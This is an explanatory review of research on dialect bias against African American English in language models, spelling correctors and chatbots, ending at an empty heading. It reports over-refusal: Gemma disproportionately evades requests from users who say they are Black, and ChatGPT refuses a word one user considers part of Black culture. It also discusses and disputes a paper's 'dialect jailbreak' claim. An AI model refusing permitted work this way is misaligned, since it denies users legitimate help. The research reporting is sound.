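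In a separate test, the models labeled each post as positive, negative or neutral. Changing the dialect shouldn't change the label, but a slight change of meaning in translation might. The researchers therefore looked only at posts for which a model gave the same label to the original tweet and to the version translated back into AAE. For those posts, Gemma-3 gave the mainstream English version a different label 13 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 48 percent of the time.

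Dialect probably doesn't explain all of Llama's 48 percent. Llama and the DeepSeek model often gave different labels even to two AAE versions of the same post. A model that labels erratically will sometimes give the same label twice by chance and a different one the third time.

### Steering a model towards AAE

The same study tried a remedy called activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it writes and requires no retraining. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of openings, one in AAE and one in mainstream English, through each model and recorded these numbers at the last word. For each layer, they subtracted the mainstream numbers from the AAE numbers and averaged the differences to get a "dialect direction."

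They then had to find out which layers mattered. They scrambled the model's input at the AAE words, restored the original numbers at one layer at a time, and checked how far this moved the model towards the AAE continuation. They kept the four layers with the largest effect. While the model was writing, they added the dialect direction at those layers:

new numbers = old numbers + strength × layer weight × dialect direction

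The researchers gave more weight to layers that had more effect on the preference. They chose the strength using one set of examples and measured the results on another.

They compared steering with several alternatives. Context-aware decoding gives the user's opening more influence over each new word. Fine-tuning trains the model further, in this case on continuations that match the dialect of the opening. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening.

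| Model | Unchanged | Context-aware decoding | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39% | 44% | 45% | 58% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 33% | 39% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 30% | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 44% | 50% | 51% | 66% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 46% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 47% | 54% | 65% |

Steering added 18 to 24 points, roughly twice as much as fine-tuning and more than instructions in the prompt, with or without examples. But the steered models still matched the user's dialect only somewhat more often than the 50 percent expected by chance, except for Mistral's, which didn't beat chance.

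The side effects were mostly small. When given mainstream openings, the models chose the mainstream continuation about as often as before. Perplexity on mainstream text rose by less than 5 percent in five models and by 19 percent in Phi-3. Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic changed by at most 2.5 points.

Three native AAE speakers also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect 73 percent of the time and the unsteered one 10 percent. They called 5 percent of the steered continuations exaggerated, compared with 35 percent of the unsteered ones. All three were members of the research team, so a test with outside judges would be more convincing.

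Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, so users and outside researchers can't apply it to a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. The study's title is also slightly broader than its tests support. The models favored mainstream continuations, so a tool built on them would probably drift away from a user's AAE, but the researchers did not test any product that edits people's text.

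### What users receive

A chatbot can understand a question in African American English even if it replies in mainstream English, so the studies that matter most to users examine the quality of the answers.

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which then powered ChatGPT, on standard American English, standard British English and eight other varieties, including AAE, Indian English and Jamaican English. They first gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each variety and counted how many of the variety's distinctive features reappeared in its replies. The replies kept 78 percent of the features of standard American English and 3 percent of those of AAE (2 out of 63).

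Native speakers of each variety rated replies on five-point scales for qualities such as warmth, condescension and understanding. When GPT-3.5 Turbo simply answered the message, its replies to the eight non-standard varieties were rated worse on average than its replies to the standard ones, by 19 percent for stereotyping, 25 percent for demeaning content, 15 percent for condescension and 9 percent for understanding.

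News reports and later papers often repeat these averages, but they don't describe AAE well. Raters found replies to the other seven varieties more stereotyping than replies to standard English, but not replies to AAE. They found replies to AAE and Irish English the least demeaning of the eight. AAE speakers did rate the replies to AAE as more condescending and less natural. One said that AAE speakers are used to code-switching but "a chatbot can't make those tweaks", which left the replies "just a little...off".

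Fleisig and colleagues had expected worse results for AAE and suggest that OpenAI may have worked specifically on AAE, though they found no confirmation. The sample may also be too small to support much of a conclusion about any one variety. Speakers of each variety rated about 88 replies on average, and only half of those came from GPT-3.5 Turbo answering normally. The other half came from models instructed to imitate the user's style, which made stereotyping worse. OpenAI has long since replaced both models.

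Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, checked whether a chatbot's answers were right, rather than how readers rated them. They tested Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, starting with example questions Amazon had published, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. A rule-based program called Multi-VALUE then rewrote these in AAE and four other varieties. The researchers also made versions without capital letters, without punctuation and with typing errors. This gave 720 prompts, which they typed into the app by hand.

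Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to the AAE questions than to the mainstream ones. Typing errors generally lowered accuracy, especially for questions in the non-standard varieties. Many of the wrong answers came from leaving out "is" or "are". Rufus got 6 of 108 product questions wrong when they included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", and 25 of 36 wrong when they omitted it, as in "This jacket machine washable?" Without the verb, it searched for other jackets instead of answering from the product page.

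Thirty-six questions is a small sample, but the difference between 6 and 69 percent is far too large to be due to chance. Rufus treated questions without a verb as searches, perhaps because they resemble what people type into a search box. The shopper would have to notice the problem and rephrase the question in mainstream English. Harvey and colleagues point out that Amazon could greatly improve the service by training Rufus to handle this one pattern. They tested an early version, which Amazon had opened to all its US customers in September 2024 and still called a beta.

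### Writing in AAE and saying one is Black

A chatbot can also learn a user's race directly, either from the user or from personal details the company has stored from earlier conversations. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested stated identity and dialect separately. They asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. They gave the instruction in mainstream English with the statement "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", in AAE with no stated identity, and in mainstream English with no stated identity. They also ran matching conditions for white and Singaporean users.

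Qwen never refused. Gemma often failed to complete the sentence, and its output was usually a request for more information rather than a reference to a policy. It did this 630 times (28 percent of all the prompts) for users who said they were Black, 116 times (5 percent) for the AAE instruction and 95 times (4 percent) for the plain one.

Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that AAE bypasses the model's safety training. Their counts don't support that, since Gemma evaded the plain mainstream request slightly less often than the AAE one. Leaving out the personal details lowered the number of evasions. Those details led to evasions whatever the race, with the white and Singaporean introductions together accounting for another 848. The Black introduction still had the worst effect, raising the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points over the white one.

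The completed sentences were of about the same quality, measured by similarity to the Wikipedia text, whether the instruction was in AAE or plain mainstream English, though the AAE instruction led to slightly more negative wording. For Gemma, then, stating a Black identity did much more harm than writing in AAE. But the AAE condition used only one instruction, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model. It begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" and goes on "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which isn't grammatical in any variety of English.

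### What a model may infer about the writer

A language model may also associate AAE with negative stereotypes about the writer. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models, including GPT-4, pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in mainstream English, and asked about the people who wrote them. The models linked the AAE tweets with more negative adjectives, lower-status jobs and more criminality. They described African Americans much more favourably when the prompts named them outright. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, summarise the explanation that tuning on human feedback had suppressed open racism in the models' answers but left the associations with dialect in place.

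Abdullah and Orji then applied the method to housing by asking ten open models to judge the writers of 260 sentences as tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten linked AAE with more negative adjectives than they did mainstream English. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that this kind of prejudice "sits in the probabilities the model assigns to words". Someone reading a chatbot's replies might therefore never see it. The prejudice would matter more if a landlord used the model to sort applications.

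Sorting involves comparison, which seems to increase bias against AAE. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate AAE and non-AAE versions of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. When rating each tweet separately, all three models scored the AAE versions as less articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. When DeepSeek-V3 saw both versions together, the gaps between its ratings grew by about half on average across all the traits.

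In these side-by-side comparisons, telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the gap. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann's finding that models respond more favorably when race is stated explicitly. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann's prompts named a group of people, while Kondapally's named a dialect.

All three studies took their tweets from the same collection, and Harvey and colleagues found serious faults in it. The workers who translated the AAE tweets into mainstream English had instructions to correct the punctuation, remove emoticons and spell out abbreviations. Many also removed swear words, which they had been told not to do. In more than a tenth of the cases Harvey and colleagues checked, the AAE tweet had more swearing than its translation. In any dialect, a tweet looks ruder with more swearing and less articulate without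 punctuation. The models are probably biased against AAE, given how often the bias appears, but results based on these tweets are likely to exaggerate it.

### Machine-made AAE and real messages

Several of these results depend on AAE text produced by conversion programs, not by AAE speakers. Researchers use these programs because they are cheap and can change a question's dialect without changing its meaning. One such program, Multi-VALUE, draws on linguists' records of which features occur in each dialect. It inserts an obligatory feature every time, a fairly common one 60 percent of the time and a rare one 30 percent of the time. It leaves most vocabulary unchanged, and a sentence can end up with an odd mixture of features. One of the AAE questions for Rufus was "this here jacket machine washable?"

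The direction in which this distorts the results is unclear. The reward-model study suggests that synthetic AAE can overstate a bias, since the consistent preference for mainstream English disappeared when people had written the AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites two other studies as evidence that synthetic AAE understates the effects of the real dialect. Both could be true, because a model that scores style might give awkward conversions lower scores, while a model answering questions might handle a few rule-made changes well but do worse with real slang and spelling.

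The Rufus finding is less vulnerable to this problem than most findings. Leaving out "is" or "are" is one of the best-documented features of AAE, and a person could easily type "This jacket machine washable?" The overall error rate for AAE is less certain because it depends on how many AAE features the program put into each question.

People really wrote the tweets, but they wrote them for friends and followers, not chatbots. Many AAE speakers switch to mainstream English when they use a machine. Those who do may never encounter the failures these studies describe, but they bear the burden of switching. Others may use a few AAE features without noticing. Harvey and colleagues say that the best test would use prompts from AAE speakers themselves, and they leave it to later work to determine how closely converted prompts resemble what those speakers would type.

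## How writing tools correct Black users' words and names

Writing tools change a user's message or mark parts of it as wrong, whereas a chatbot that misreads a message gives a bad answer but leaves the message as typed. Spelling correctors mostly change or flag words and names that are missing from their developers' text collections, and grammar checkers and rewriting tools change or flag sentences that break the rules of mainstream English. The fullest account of how Black Americans experience these corrections is a study of 13 people. Many resented the corrections, and many also valued the tools for formal writing.

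### How a spelling corrector chooses

A simple spelling corrector needs a large collection of text and a way to measure how much two words differ. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one word into the other, where each change adds, removes or replaces a letter or swaps two neighboring letters. In his teaching slides, the computational linguist Dan Jurafsky says that 80 percent of spelling errors are within one change of the intended word and almost all are within two.

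Programming Praxis' *A Statisticle Speling Korrecter* (2009), a programming exercise, describes a rule that the computer scientist Peter Norvig built on this measure. If the typed word appears in the collection, the corrector leaves it alone. Otherwise it picks the most frequent known word one change away. If there are none, it tries words two changes away and, failing that, leaves the typed word unchanged.

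More refined correctors allow for some slips being likelier than others. They pick the word w with the highest score:

score = P(typed letters | w) × P(w)

The first part is the chance that someone who meant w would type those letters. The second is w's share of all the words in a collection of text. Lecture slides for *Introduction to Information Retrieval* give counts for the candidates to replace "acress", from a collection of about 404 million words. "Across" occurs 120,844 times, "actress" 9,321 times and "cress" 220 times. All three differ from "acress" by one change, so Norvig's rule would replace it with "across" even if the writer meant "cress".

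In the phrase "on fleek", "fleek" means perfect or exactly right. It is one letter away from both "fleet" and "fleck". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spelling corrector's text collection contains "fleet" 10,000 times and "fleck" 250 times, and that users are equally likely to mistype either word as "fleek". The corrector then scores "fleet" 40 times as high as "fleck". If the collection doesn't contain "fleek", that word scores zero, however carefully the user typed it.

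Under Norvig's rule, a single appearance of "fleek" in the collection would protect it from correction. One appearance may not be enough for correctors that also look for real words typed by mistake, such as "form" for "from". Suppose "fleet" appears 10,000 times, and people type the word they mean 95 percent of the time and mistype "fleet" as "fleek" once in a thousand times. "Fleet" then scores 10,000 × 0.001, or 10 (leaving out the total number of words, which is the same for both). "Fleek" scores 0.95 per appearance, so it needs 11 appearances to outscore "fleet". That is very few in a large collection, but new slang may not appear that often until the developers next update their text.

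The same rule applies to names. "Tiana" is one letter away from both "Diana" and "tiara", so a corrector without "Tiana" on its word list could suggest either. A longer name may be more than two changes away from any known word. Autocorrect would then leave it alone, but a spelling checker would still underline it, because it underlines any word that isn't on its list.

*Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, a textbook appendix, adds that a corrector can favor words that fit the context. This would keep it from changing "fleek" only if the developers' text included phrases like "on fleek".

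### Grammar checkers and rewriting tools

Older grammar checkers apply rules that people wrote by hand, such as one that flags a singular subject followed by a verb without "-s". Many newer ones use a model that developers trained on sentences with mistakes, each paired with an editor's corrected version. If the editors followed mainstream rules, the model learns to replace AAE grammar along with real mistakes.

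Only some of these replacements change the meaning. The AAE sentences below come from the guide that Fleisig and colleagues wrote for people marking dialect features. The corrections follow mainstream grammar and are not recorded output from any product.

| AAE sentence | Mainstream correction | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| He eat. | He eats. | None |
| She tall. | She is tall. | None |
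| They be waking up too early. | They are waking up too early. | It may no longer be clear that this is a habit |
| They been left. | They have been left. | "They left long ago" becomes "someone left them behind" |

The last correction is the worst because it produces a sentence that looks ordinary, so a reader has no reason to suspect that the writer meant something else.

Rewriting tools such as QuillBot and ChatGPT produce a whole new sentence, so they can change grammar, vocabulary and tone at once. Language models tend to use mainstream wording, so a user who only wanted a clearer sentence may get one that no longer sounds like them.

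### Thirteen Black users

For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed Black Americans about writing tools and watched them use two. The lead author advertised a screening survey on Instagram and LinkedIn, in large group chats and on university Slack channels. Of the 172 people who replied, 71 qualified and 13 completed both parts of the study. The interviews probably took place in 2023, since one participant mentions that as the current year. The researchers don't say which version of ChatGPT they used.

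The 13 participants are not typical of Black Americans. Twelve were under 35, ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and the other three had an associate's degree or were still in college. At least seven studied or worked in computing or a related field. Participants had to have used writing tools before, so the study excluded people who avoid them. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to volunteer. The results show what kinds of problems occur and how people interpret them, but not how common they are.

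Black members of the research team led the sessions, which lasted about an hour. They first asked which writing tools participants had used, then asked about Black American culture and the good and bad sides of being Black in America, and then asked what participants thought of the tools. They asked directly whether autocorrect had features that excluded Black people and whether it helped with challenges Black people face. The order of the questions may have led some participants to think of race when explaining an ordinary software failure.

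Each participant then spent about three minutes in Google Docs writing a message to a best friend about some gossip. Participants were encouraged to use slang and told not to fix mistakes. The participant and the interviewer discussed Google's suggestions, and the interviewer pasted the message into ChatGPT and asked for ten more sentences in the same tone and vernacular.

### Altered messages and flagged names

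Autocorrect caused participants the most trouble in messages to friends and family. A systems administrator said that when she used slang, "it will just change everything" until the message made no sense. A graduate student had to go back and restore her words. Another participant had tried to train her phone to accept her words, but it kept correcting them.

A portfolio manager said these tools missed the way Black people speak informally because "it wasn't built for us". She was right about the general problem, but her example was a guess. She expected that if she typed "fleek", the software would ask whether she meant "flake". Norvig's rule would offer "fleet" or "fleck" first, since each is one change away and "flake" is two.

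Corrections to names upset people in a different way, because a name isn't informal language and its owner knows how to spell it. One man said that software marked his middle name as a mistake. A woman whose name was also flagged said "I hate that red squiggly thing", and that the line made her self-conscious about words she knew were right. Participants felt that software seldom flagged names they associated with white people. Basoah and colleagues didn't test this with a list of names.

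Most of the examples participants gave were slang or names. They talked about AAE in general but described few corrections to grammatical features such as habitual "be". The study is therefore better evidence about spelling correctors than about grammar checkers.

When the woman who hated the red line tested Google Docs, it corrected almost nothing in her gossip, not even "baby mama". This surprised her, and she said that the tool didn't affect her voice. The participant who had tried to train her phone also called spellcheck convenient and said she had "no issues with it", apart from a rare problem with certain words.

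### "It wasn't built for us"

Many participants concluded that developers had not considered Black people. One thought companies had assumed Black people wouldn't use the tools much. Another said inclusion was an afterthought, meant to prevent an uproar. Two men said new phones were better suited to what a white person would say.

The researchers inferred this from how the products behaved and didn't interview any developers. A word list drawn from mainstream text would produce the same red lines even if nobody intended to exclude Black users. But someone at the company still had to decide that the list was good enough to release, and might have decided otherwise if their own name had been missing from it.

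Participants also feared that constant correction would gradually erase Black language and culture. A graduate student worried that children would use AI and conclude that "this is the only way that you're supposed to speak". Another participant said that people assume the software is smarter than they are because it has access to the whole internet, while they have only their own experience. They may then accept a correction even when they were right.

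The study can't show whether this is happening, because each person took part only once. An experiment with a different group gives the fear some support. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write about their own cultures with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants toward Western writing styles and saved them less time than they saved the Americans. Nobody knows whether the change would last after the experiment, or whether AAE speakers' writing would change as much.

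### ChatGPT continues the story

Participants differed over ChatGPT's attempt to continue their gossip. One gave it an "A for effort" but said it wasn't how she would speak. Another called it cute but repetitive. ChatGPT turned a third participant's story about spilled coffee into a lecture about taking responsibility for one's actions, which she said read like a script.

The harshest reaction came from a graduate student in informatics, who called ChatGPT's continuation "almost disrespectful" and said it reminded her of Black characters in films from the 1970s. She was also uncomfortable that software from outside her community was repeating her community's language back to her. The interviewer had asked ChatGPT to keep the vernacular, so her reaction doesn't show what it would have written without that instruction. The experiments on imitation described later test such reactions with more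 people.

ChatGPT could also sound too white. One man used it to write dialogue between himself and someone else, and it wrote "Hey, dude". Correcting it several times didn't help. It also refused to include a word in a script that it treated as offensive but he regarded as part of Black culture. He wrote that part himself, though he was partly glad ChatGPT had refused.

Two other participants wanted the tools to use more AAE, one because it would make the tools more inclusive. Even the student who disliked the continuation thought AI should understand AAE and perhaps reply in it, as long as it avoided stereotypes. Participants broadly wanted the tools to understand AAE but disagreed about whether the tools should use it.

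### Professional polish

Many of the same people liked what writing tools did for their emails, essays and job applications. One used ChatGPT to polish her emails and essays so she would come across as a better student. Another thought it could help people get past automated screening of job applications. A business analyst said the tools would help Black people communicate confidently with people all over the world.

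This can be seen as ordinary, useful help. Employers and teachers expect mainstream English, and people who write it less often have to spend more time on it or pay someone to check it. A free tool saves them some of that time or money. The man who got "Hey, dude" also told ChatGPT whether each email was for a friend or a professional contact, and which language to use. He was choosing a style to suit the reader, as people do when they code-switch.

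Grammarly's corrections can also be seen as pressure to conform. The portfolio manager said people use Grammarly to sound more intelligent, and "now you sound like an American person, or like a Caucasian person". She didn't equate American with white, but she thought some people did. On this view, the tool helps Black users meet a standard that is unfair to them, while making that standard look like simple correctness.

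Thompson and Pokhrel, two white writing instructors, take the second view in *GenAI*. They argue that college writing rewards white mainstream English, so students who speak other languages or dialects may feel compelled to use AI to produce it. They would rather change the assignments than build AI that imitates more dialects. But Pokhrel, who has taught at a historically Black university, found that students who criticized standard English in their essays often seemed to want to write those essays in standard English, perhaps because they preferred it or were thinking of their grades.

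A tool can help someone get a job and also strengthen the expectation that applicants write the way it suggests. Whether the user asked for help matters a great deal. Few participants objected to polishing a cover letter, but one objected to corrections in her private messages: "This is my own little chat bubble, like go away."

The informatics student suggested separate settings for formal and informal writing, an "academic mode" and a "writer's mode", then withdrew the idea because it would still treat standard English as the only academic kind. Her objection is fair, but such a setting would at least stop the software from correcting a text to a friend. The study did not measure whether polished writing brought better grades or more interviews, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

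### Who feels included, and who comes under suspicion

In an experiment reported in the doctoral dissertation *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, Kadoma (2026) had 738 US adults write to a manager asking for a promotion. Most had automatic suggestions from GPT-4, in either a self-assured or a hesitant style, and the rest wrote alone. Kadoma asked those with the AI assistant whether it "was made for people like me" and whether it sounded like them. Roughly two-thirds agreed that it was made for people like them.

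The experiment compared genders, so it provides little evidence about Black users. The analysis divided participants by race only into a "privileged" group, presumably white participants, and everyone else. This split had no detectable effect on how much control and ownership people felt, though the privileged group felt slightly less included, with a correlation of −0.12. Black participants could have felt differently from the Asian and Hispanic participants grouped with them. The writing task, a formal request to a manager, also gave people little reason to use AAE.

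A second experiment tested whether people suspect Black writers of using AI more than they suspect white writers. Kadoma showed 334 US adults profiles of fictional freelance marketing writers, all men, with computer-generated photographs and names such as Darius Washington and Brett Larsen. Each profile came with a press release written by a person, but Kadoma edited half of the releases to include the wordy phrasing and rare words that readers associate with AI.

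Participants thought that AI had written the sample 37 percent of the time for Black freelancers and 40 percent of the time for white ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the two groups' writing about equally and were about equally willing to hire them. Whatever the freelancer's race, willingness to hire was about 10 points lower, out of 100, for each step up a five-point scale of suspicion.

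Polishing a text with AI may therefore carry a risk, but this experiment found no evidence that the risk is greater for Black writers. Thompson and Pokhrel, however, cite research finding that teachers disproportionately penalize multilingual and multidialectal students for using AI. Both findings could be right, because the settings differ. Kadoma's participants were strangers making a pretend hiring decision, and every sample was in mainstream English, whereas a teacher may know how a student usually writes. Thompson used to check for plagiarism by asking whether an essay sounded like the student, and a student who normally writes with AAE features would be more likely to fail that test after using Grammarly.

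## What happens when a tool imitates Black speech

Most chatbots reply in mainstream English unless someone asks for another variety. When a tool writes or speaks AAE, users may find it friendly, awkward or insulting, and experiments on their reactions seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, Black Americans rated AAE written by language models about as highly as the words of real people. In two others, AAE speakers trusted a chatbot less when it wrote in AAE. The tools had different tasks and instructions, which explains much of the conflict.

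### When people want a tool to use AAE

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they would want a tool to use in seven situations. The tools included a work assistant, a customer-service chatbot, an animated teacher in an online course, and software that finishes the user's emails or text messages. Participants could choose mainstream English every time, AAE every time, a tool that detects and matches the user's variety, or a setting that lets the user switch. They could also say they had no preference as long as the tool worked.

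Mainstream English and the switch were the most popular answers. People favored mainstream English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages. Many Black Americans already divide their own writing in roughly this way.

With automatic matching, the software has to guess from a few words whether someone speaks AAE, and a wrong guess could be embarrassing. The switch avoids this problem, but the survey asked about imagined products, so it can't show how many people would turn it on.

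### How authentic the imitations look

Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge short passages. Each passage began with something a person had said in an interview or posted on Twitter, and ended with either that person's own words or a continuation by GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 (the 70-billion-parameter version) or Mixtral. The raters didn't know where the ending came from. They rated their agreement with six statements, including that the ending contained features of AAE and that it sounded like someone making fun of Black speech.

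The table gives average ratings on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The interviews come from the CORAAL recordings.

| Who wrote the ending | Has AAE features: interviews | Has AAE features: tweets | Sounds mocking: interviews | Sounds mocking: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | 0.18 | −0.57 | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | 0.99 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.57 | −0.46 | 0.14 |
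| Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.66 | −0.74 | −0.20 |

The researchers had expected the models to do badly but concluded that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the human text. However, GPT-4o-mini may have overused AAE features. It scored 1.18 for them, while the real speakers scored 0.18, barely above neutral. A perfect imitation would have matched the speakers' score. People who speak AAE use its distinctive features only some of the time, so an imitator who puts one in every phrase sounds exaggerated. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some AAE speakers might find the number of features excessive.

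Spelling may account for part of the gap. CORAAL's transcripts mostly use standard spelling, while a model can write "lookin'" and "gon'". A rater would then see more AAE in the model's text than in the transcript, even if the real speaker used just as much.

The real tweets were an even weaker benchmark. On average, raters disagreed both that these tweets contained AAE features and that they sounded like something a Black American would say, so scoring higher than them is poor evidence of authenticity.

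Raters mostly disagreed that the passages were mocking, except for Llama's tweets, where the average of 0.14 means slight agreement. When asked whether they would be offended if a chatbot said it, raters gave Llama's tweets −0.07, close to neutral, and the real tweets −0.96. All three models' interview answers also scored closer to mockery than the real answers. With only about 120 ratings in each group, those differences could be due to chance, but they could also be real and modest.

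In one of the worst passages, Mixtral continued an interview with spellings such as "tuh", "mah" and "wuz", and a rater gave it the highest possible score for mockery. Most Americans pronounce "was" as "wuz", so that spelling only makes the speaker look uneducated.

Llama got the same score for a passage in mostly ordinary spelling. The interviewer had asked about a school, and Llama answered with a speech about tough neighborhoods, struggle and building "our own empire". GPT-4o-mini's answer to the same question praised the teachers because "they be lookin' out for the kids", which uses habitual "be" correctly. One rater still strongly agreed that this answer would be offensive coming from a chatbot.

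### How the models' grammar compares with real speech

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared models with people by counting grammatical features instead of asking raters. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 and a small version of Llama 3 each write a large set of tweets and 1,000 life stories in the voice of a Black interviewee. They then used software to search for seven features in the models' text, in CORAAL and in tweets from 2013 whose writers probably used AAE.

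The table shows how often five of those features appeared per 10,000 sentences by people and by GPT-4o-mini, which Sandoval and colleagues had also tested.

| Feature | Interviews: people | Interviews: GPT-4o-mini | Tweets: people | Tweets: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple negation | 515 | 23 | 250 | 205 |
| Absence of "is" or "are" | 355 | 633 | 255 | 255 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 0.7 | 242 | 116 |
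| Habitual "be" | 30 | 11 | 44 | 88 |
| Completed-action "done" | 11 | 0.1 | 14 | 3 |

GPT-4o-mini almost never wrote "ain't" in its interviews, but in its tweets it used habitual "be" twice as often as people did. The prompts probably explain much of this difference. The tweet prompt asked for AAE by name, while the interview prompt gave only the speaker's race, gender and city and asked for natural conversation. The low interview figures may therefore reflect how little AAE the model uses by default rather than how much it can produce.

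The other models had different patterns of use. In its tweets, Llama wrote "ain't" more than three times as often as people did, but used habitual "be" only a tenth as often. An imitation like this can seem exaggerated and still leave out much of the grammar, because it relies on the features that outsiders know best.

The counts for missing "is" or "are" are less reliable than the rest. The detection software was right 96 percent of the time on a small hand-checked sample, but people left out the verb in fewer than 4 percent of sentences, so a program that never detected an omission would have done about as well. The result for "ain't" is much more reliable because the software only has to find one word.

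Dunlap and McCoy also read ten life stories from each model. The prompt didn't mention hardship, yet the stories often featured a single-parent home, a dangerous neighborhood, and an escape through basketball or the military. Some also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people. The models' sentences were more positive on average than real interviewees' sentences, which gave the stories a melodramatic pattern of suffering and uplift. Real interviewees may describe hardship too, and Dunlap and McCoy don't count how many did. But the models' stories closely resembled each other and repeated many phrases, as if they were based on a stock character.

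### When the chatbot talks to the user

The raters in Sandoval and colleagues' study read somebody else's conversation, whereas *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) had AAE speakers take suggestions from a simulated assistant. Basoah and colleagues recruited Black Americans online, and 498 passed a screening test that required them to use AAE often and understand it confidently.

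Each participant watched a clip of people passing basketballs and a clip of a card trick. After each clip they got ten hard questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch. The assistant offered an answer to each question, in AAE for one clip and in mainstream English for the other. Participants could accept the answer or work it out themselves.

Participants saw only the beginning of the assistant's answer, such as "Fa sho, I feel like it's..." or "Of course, I think it's...", so they had to decide based on style alone.

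Participants relied more on the mainstream assistant (effect size 0.12), trusted it more (0.19), were more satisfied with it (0.20) and found it less frustrating (0.21). They also preferred it when they had to choose between the two (0.44). The two assistants got similar scores for warmth and sociability.

The effect size is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary:

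effect size = (average for mainstream English − average for AAE) / standard deviation

The effects on reliance and trust are very small. If the share of suggestions people accepted had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an effect of 0.12 would be a gap of three points, or about one extra accepted suggestion for every three people who answered ten questions. If trust had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on the seven-point scale, an effect of 0.19 would be a quarter of a point. The effect on preference, 0.44, is larger but still a little below what researchers usually call medium.

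These figures cover only the 399 people who said the AAE assistant "definitely" used AAE and the other assistant didn't use it at all. Leaving out people who found the AAE unconvincing may have made the reaction look milder than it was.

The phrases were often strange. GPT-4 had translated them from mainstream English, using real AAE as a guide. The researchers kept those that at least four out of five online raters, who could be of any background, identified as AAE. This test shows that a phrase is recognizable as AAE, but a caricature could also pass it. One of the ten phrases was "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be", which uses a habitual "be" in a guess about a single fact. Some of the mainstream phrases were also stilted, such as "Good day, I would answer it's".

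Finch and colleagues took 100 complete written dialogues about customer service, shopping, healthcare, education and companionship, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rewrite the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and still often used it rated the dialogues. The mainstream English version scored highest on every quality, and its lead was largest for trustworthiness and for how well it suited the chatbot's role.

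The students found light and medium AAE about as inoffensive as mainstream English. They disliked heavy AAE most. Finch and colleagues blame its spelling, which showed more than three altered pronunciations in an average turn. In one example, Llama had a math tutor say "Fust t'ing, take yo' time 'n' read da problem real good". The researchers had encouraged this by asking for AAE that outsiders would find difficult to understand.

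The rewriting also changed the chatbot's tone. One chatbot playing a motel receptionist began calling a guest "baby girl" and "sugar". Many guests would find that too familiar in any dialect, so some of the low ratings for how well the chatbot suited its role may have little to do with AAE grammar. The researchers had asked the models to sound like a middle-aged Black woman, but the students commented that most sounded like a young man.

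### A Black voice with mainstream wording

Finch and colleagues then turned the conversations into speech, using software that copies a voice from a short recording. They gave it a clip of a Black woman speaking in a CORAAL interview. An earlier team had trained a synthetic Black voice with an actor but hadn't released it. The copied voice read the chatbot's lines in mainstream English and in all three strengths of AAE. For comparison, a voice with a standard American accent read the mainstream version.

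The Black voice did best with mainstream wording. Listeners would rather talk to this combination than to the standard voice, and they rated it higher for understanding the user, being easy to talk to, suiting its role and being similar to themselves. Adding light AAE also made the chatbot seem warmer than the standard version. Heavy AAE again did badly.

The improvements were modest, and only eight people, all from one university, rated the spoken chatbots, so one poor or appealing recording could have affected the ratings a good deal. The Black voice was also less clear than the standard one, perhaps because developers train this kind of software mostly on mainstream speech. The result is still useful because it separates the effect of accent from that of wording. These listeners liked hearing a Black voice, even though text in AAE had lowered a chatbot's ratings.

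A tool that speaks can pronounce "test" as "tes'" without anyone seeing a misspelled word, and listeners who know the accent may hardly notice. In writing, the apostrophe draws attention to the pronunciation and makes it look incorrect.

### Why the results differ

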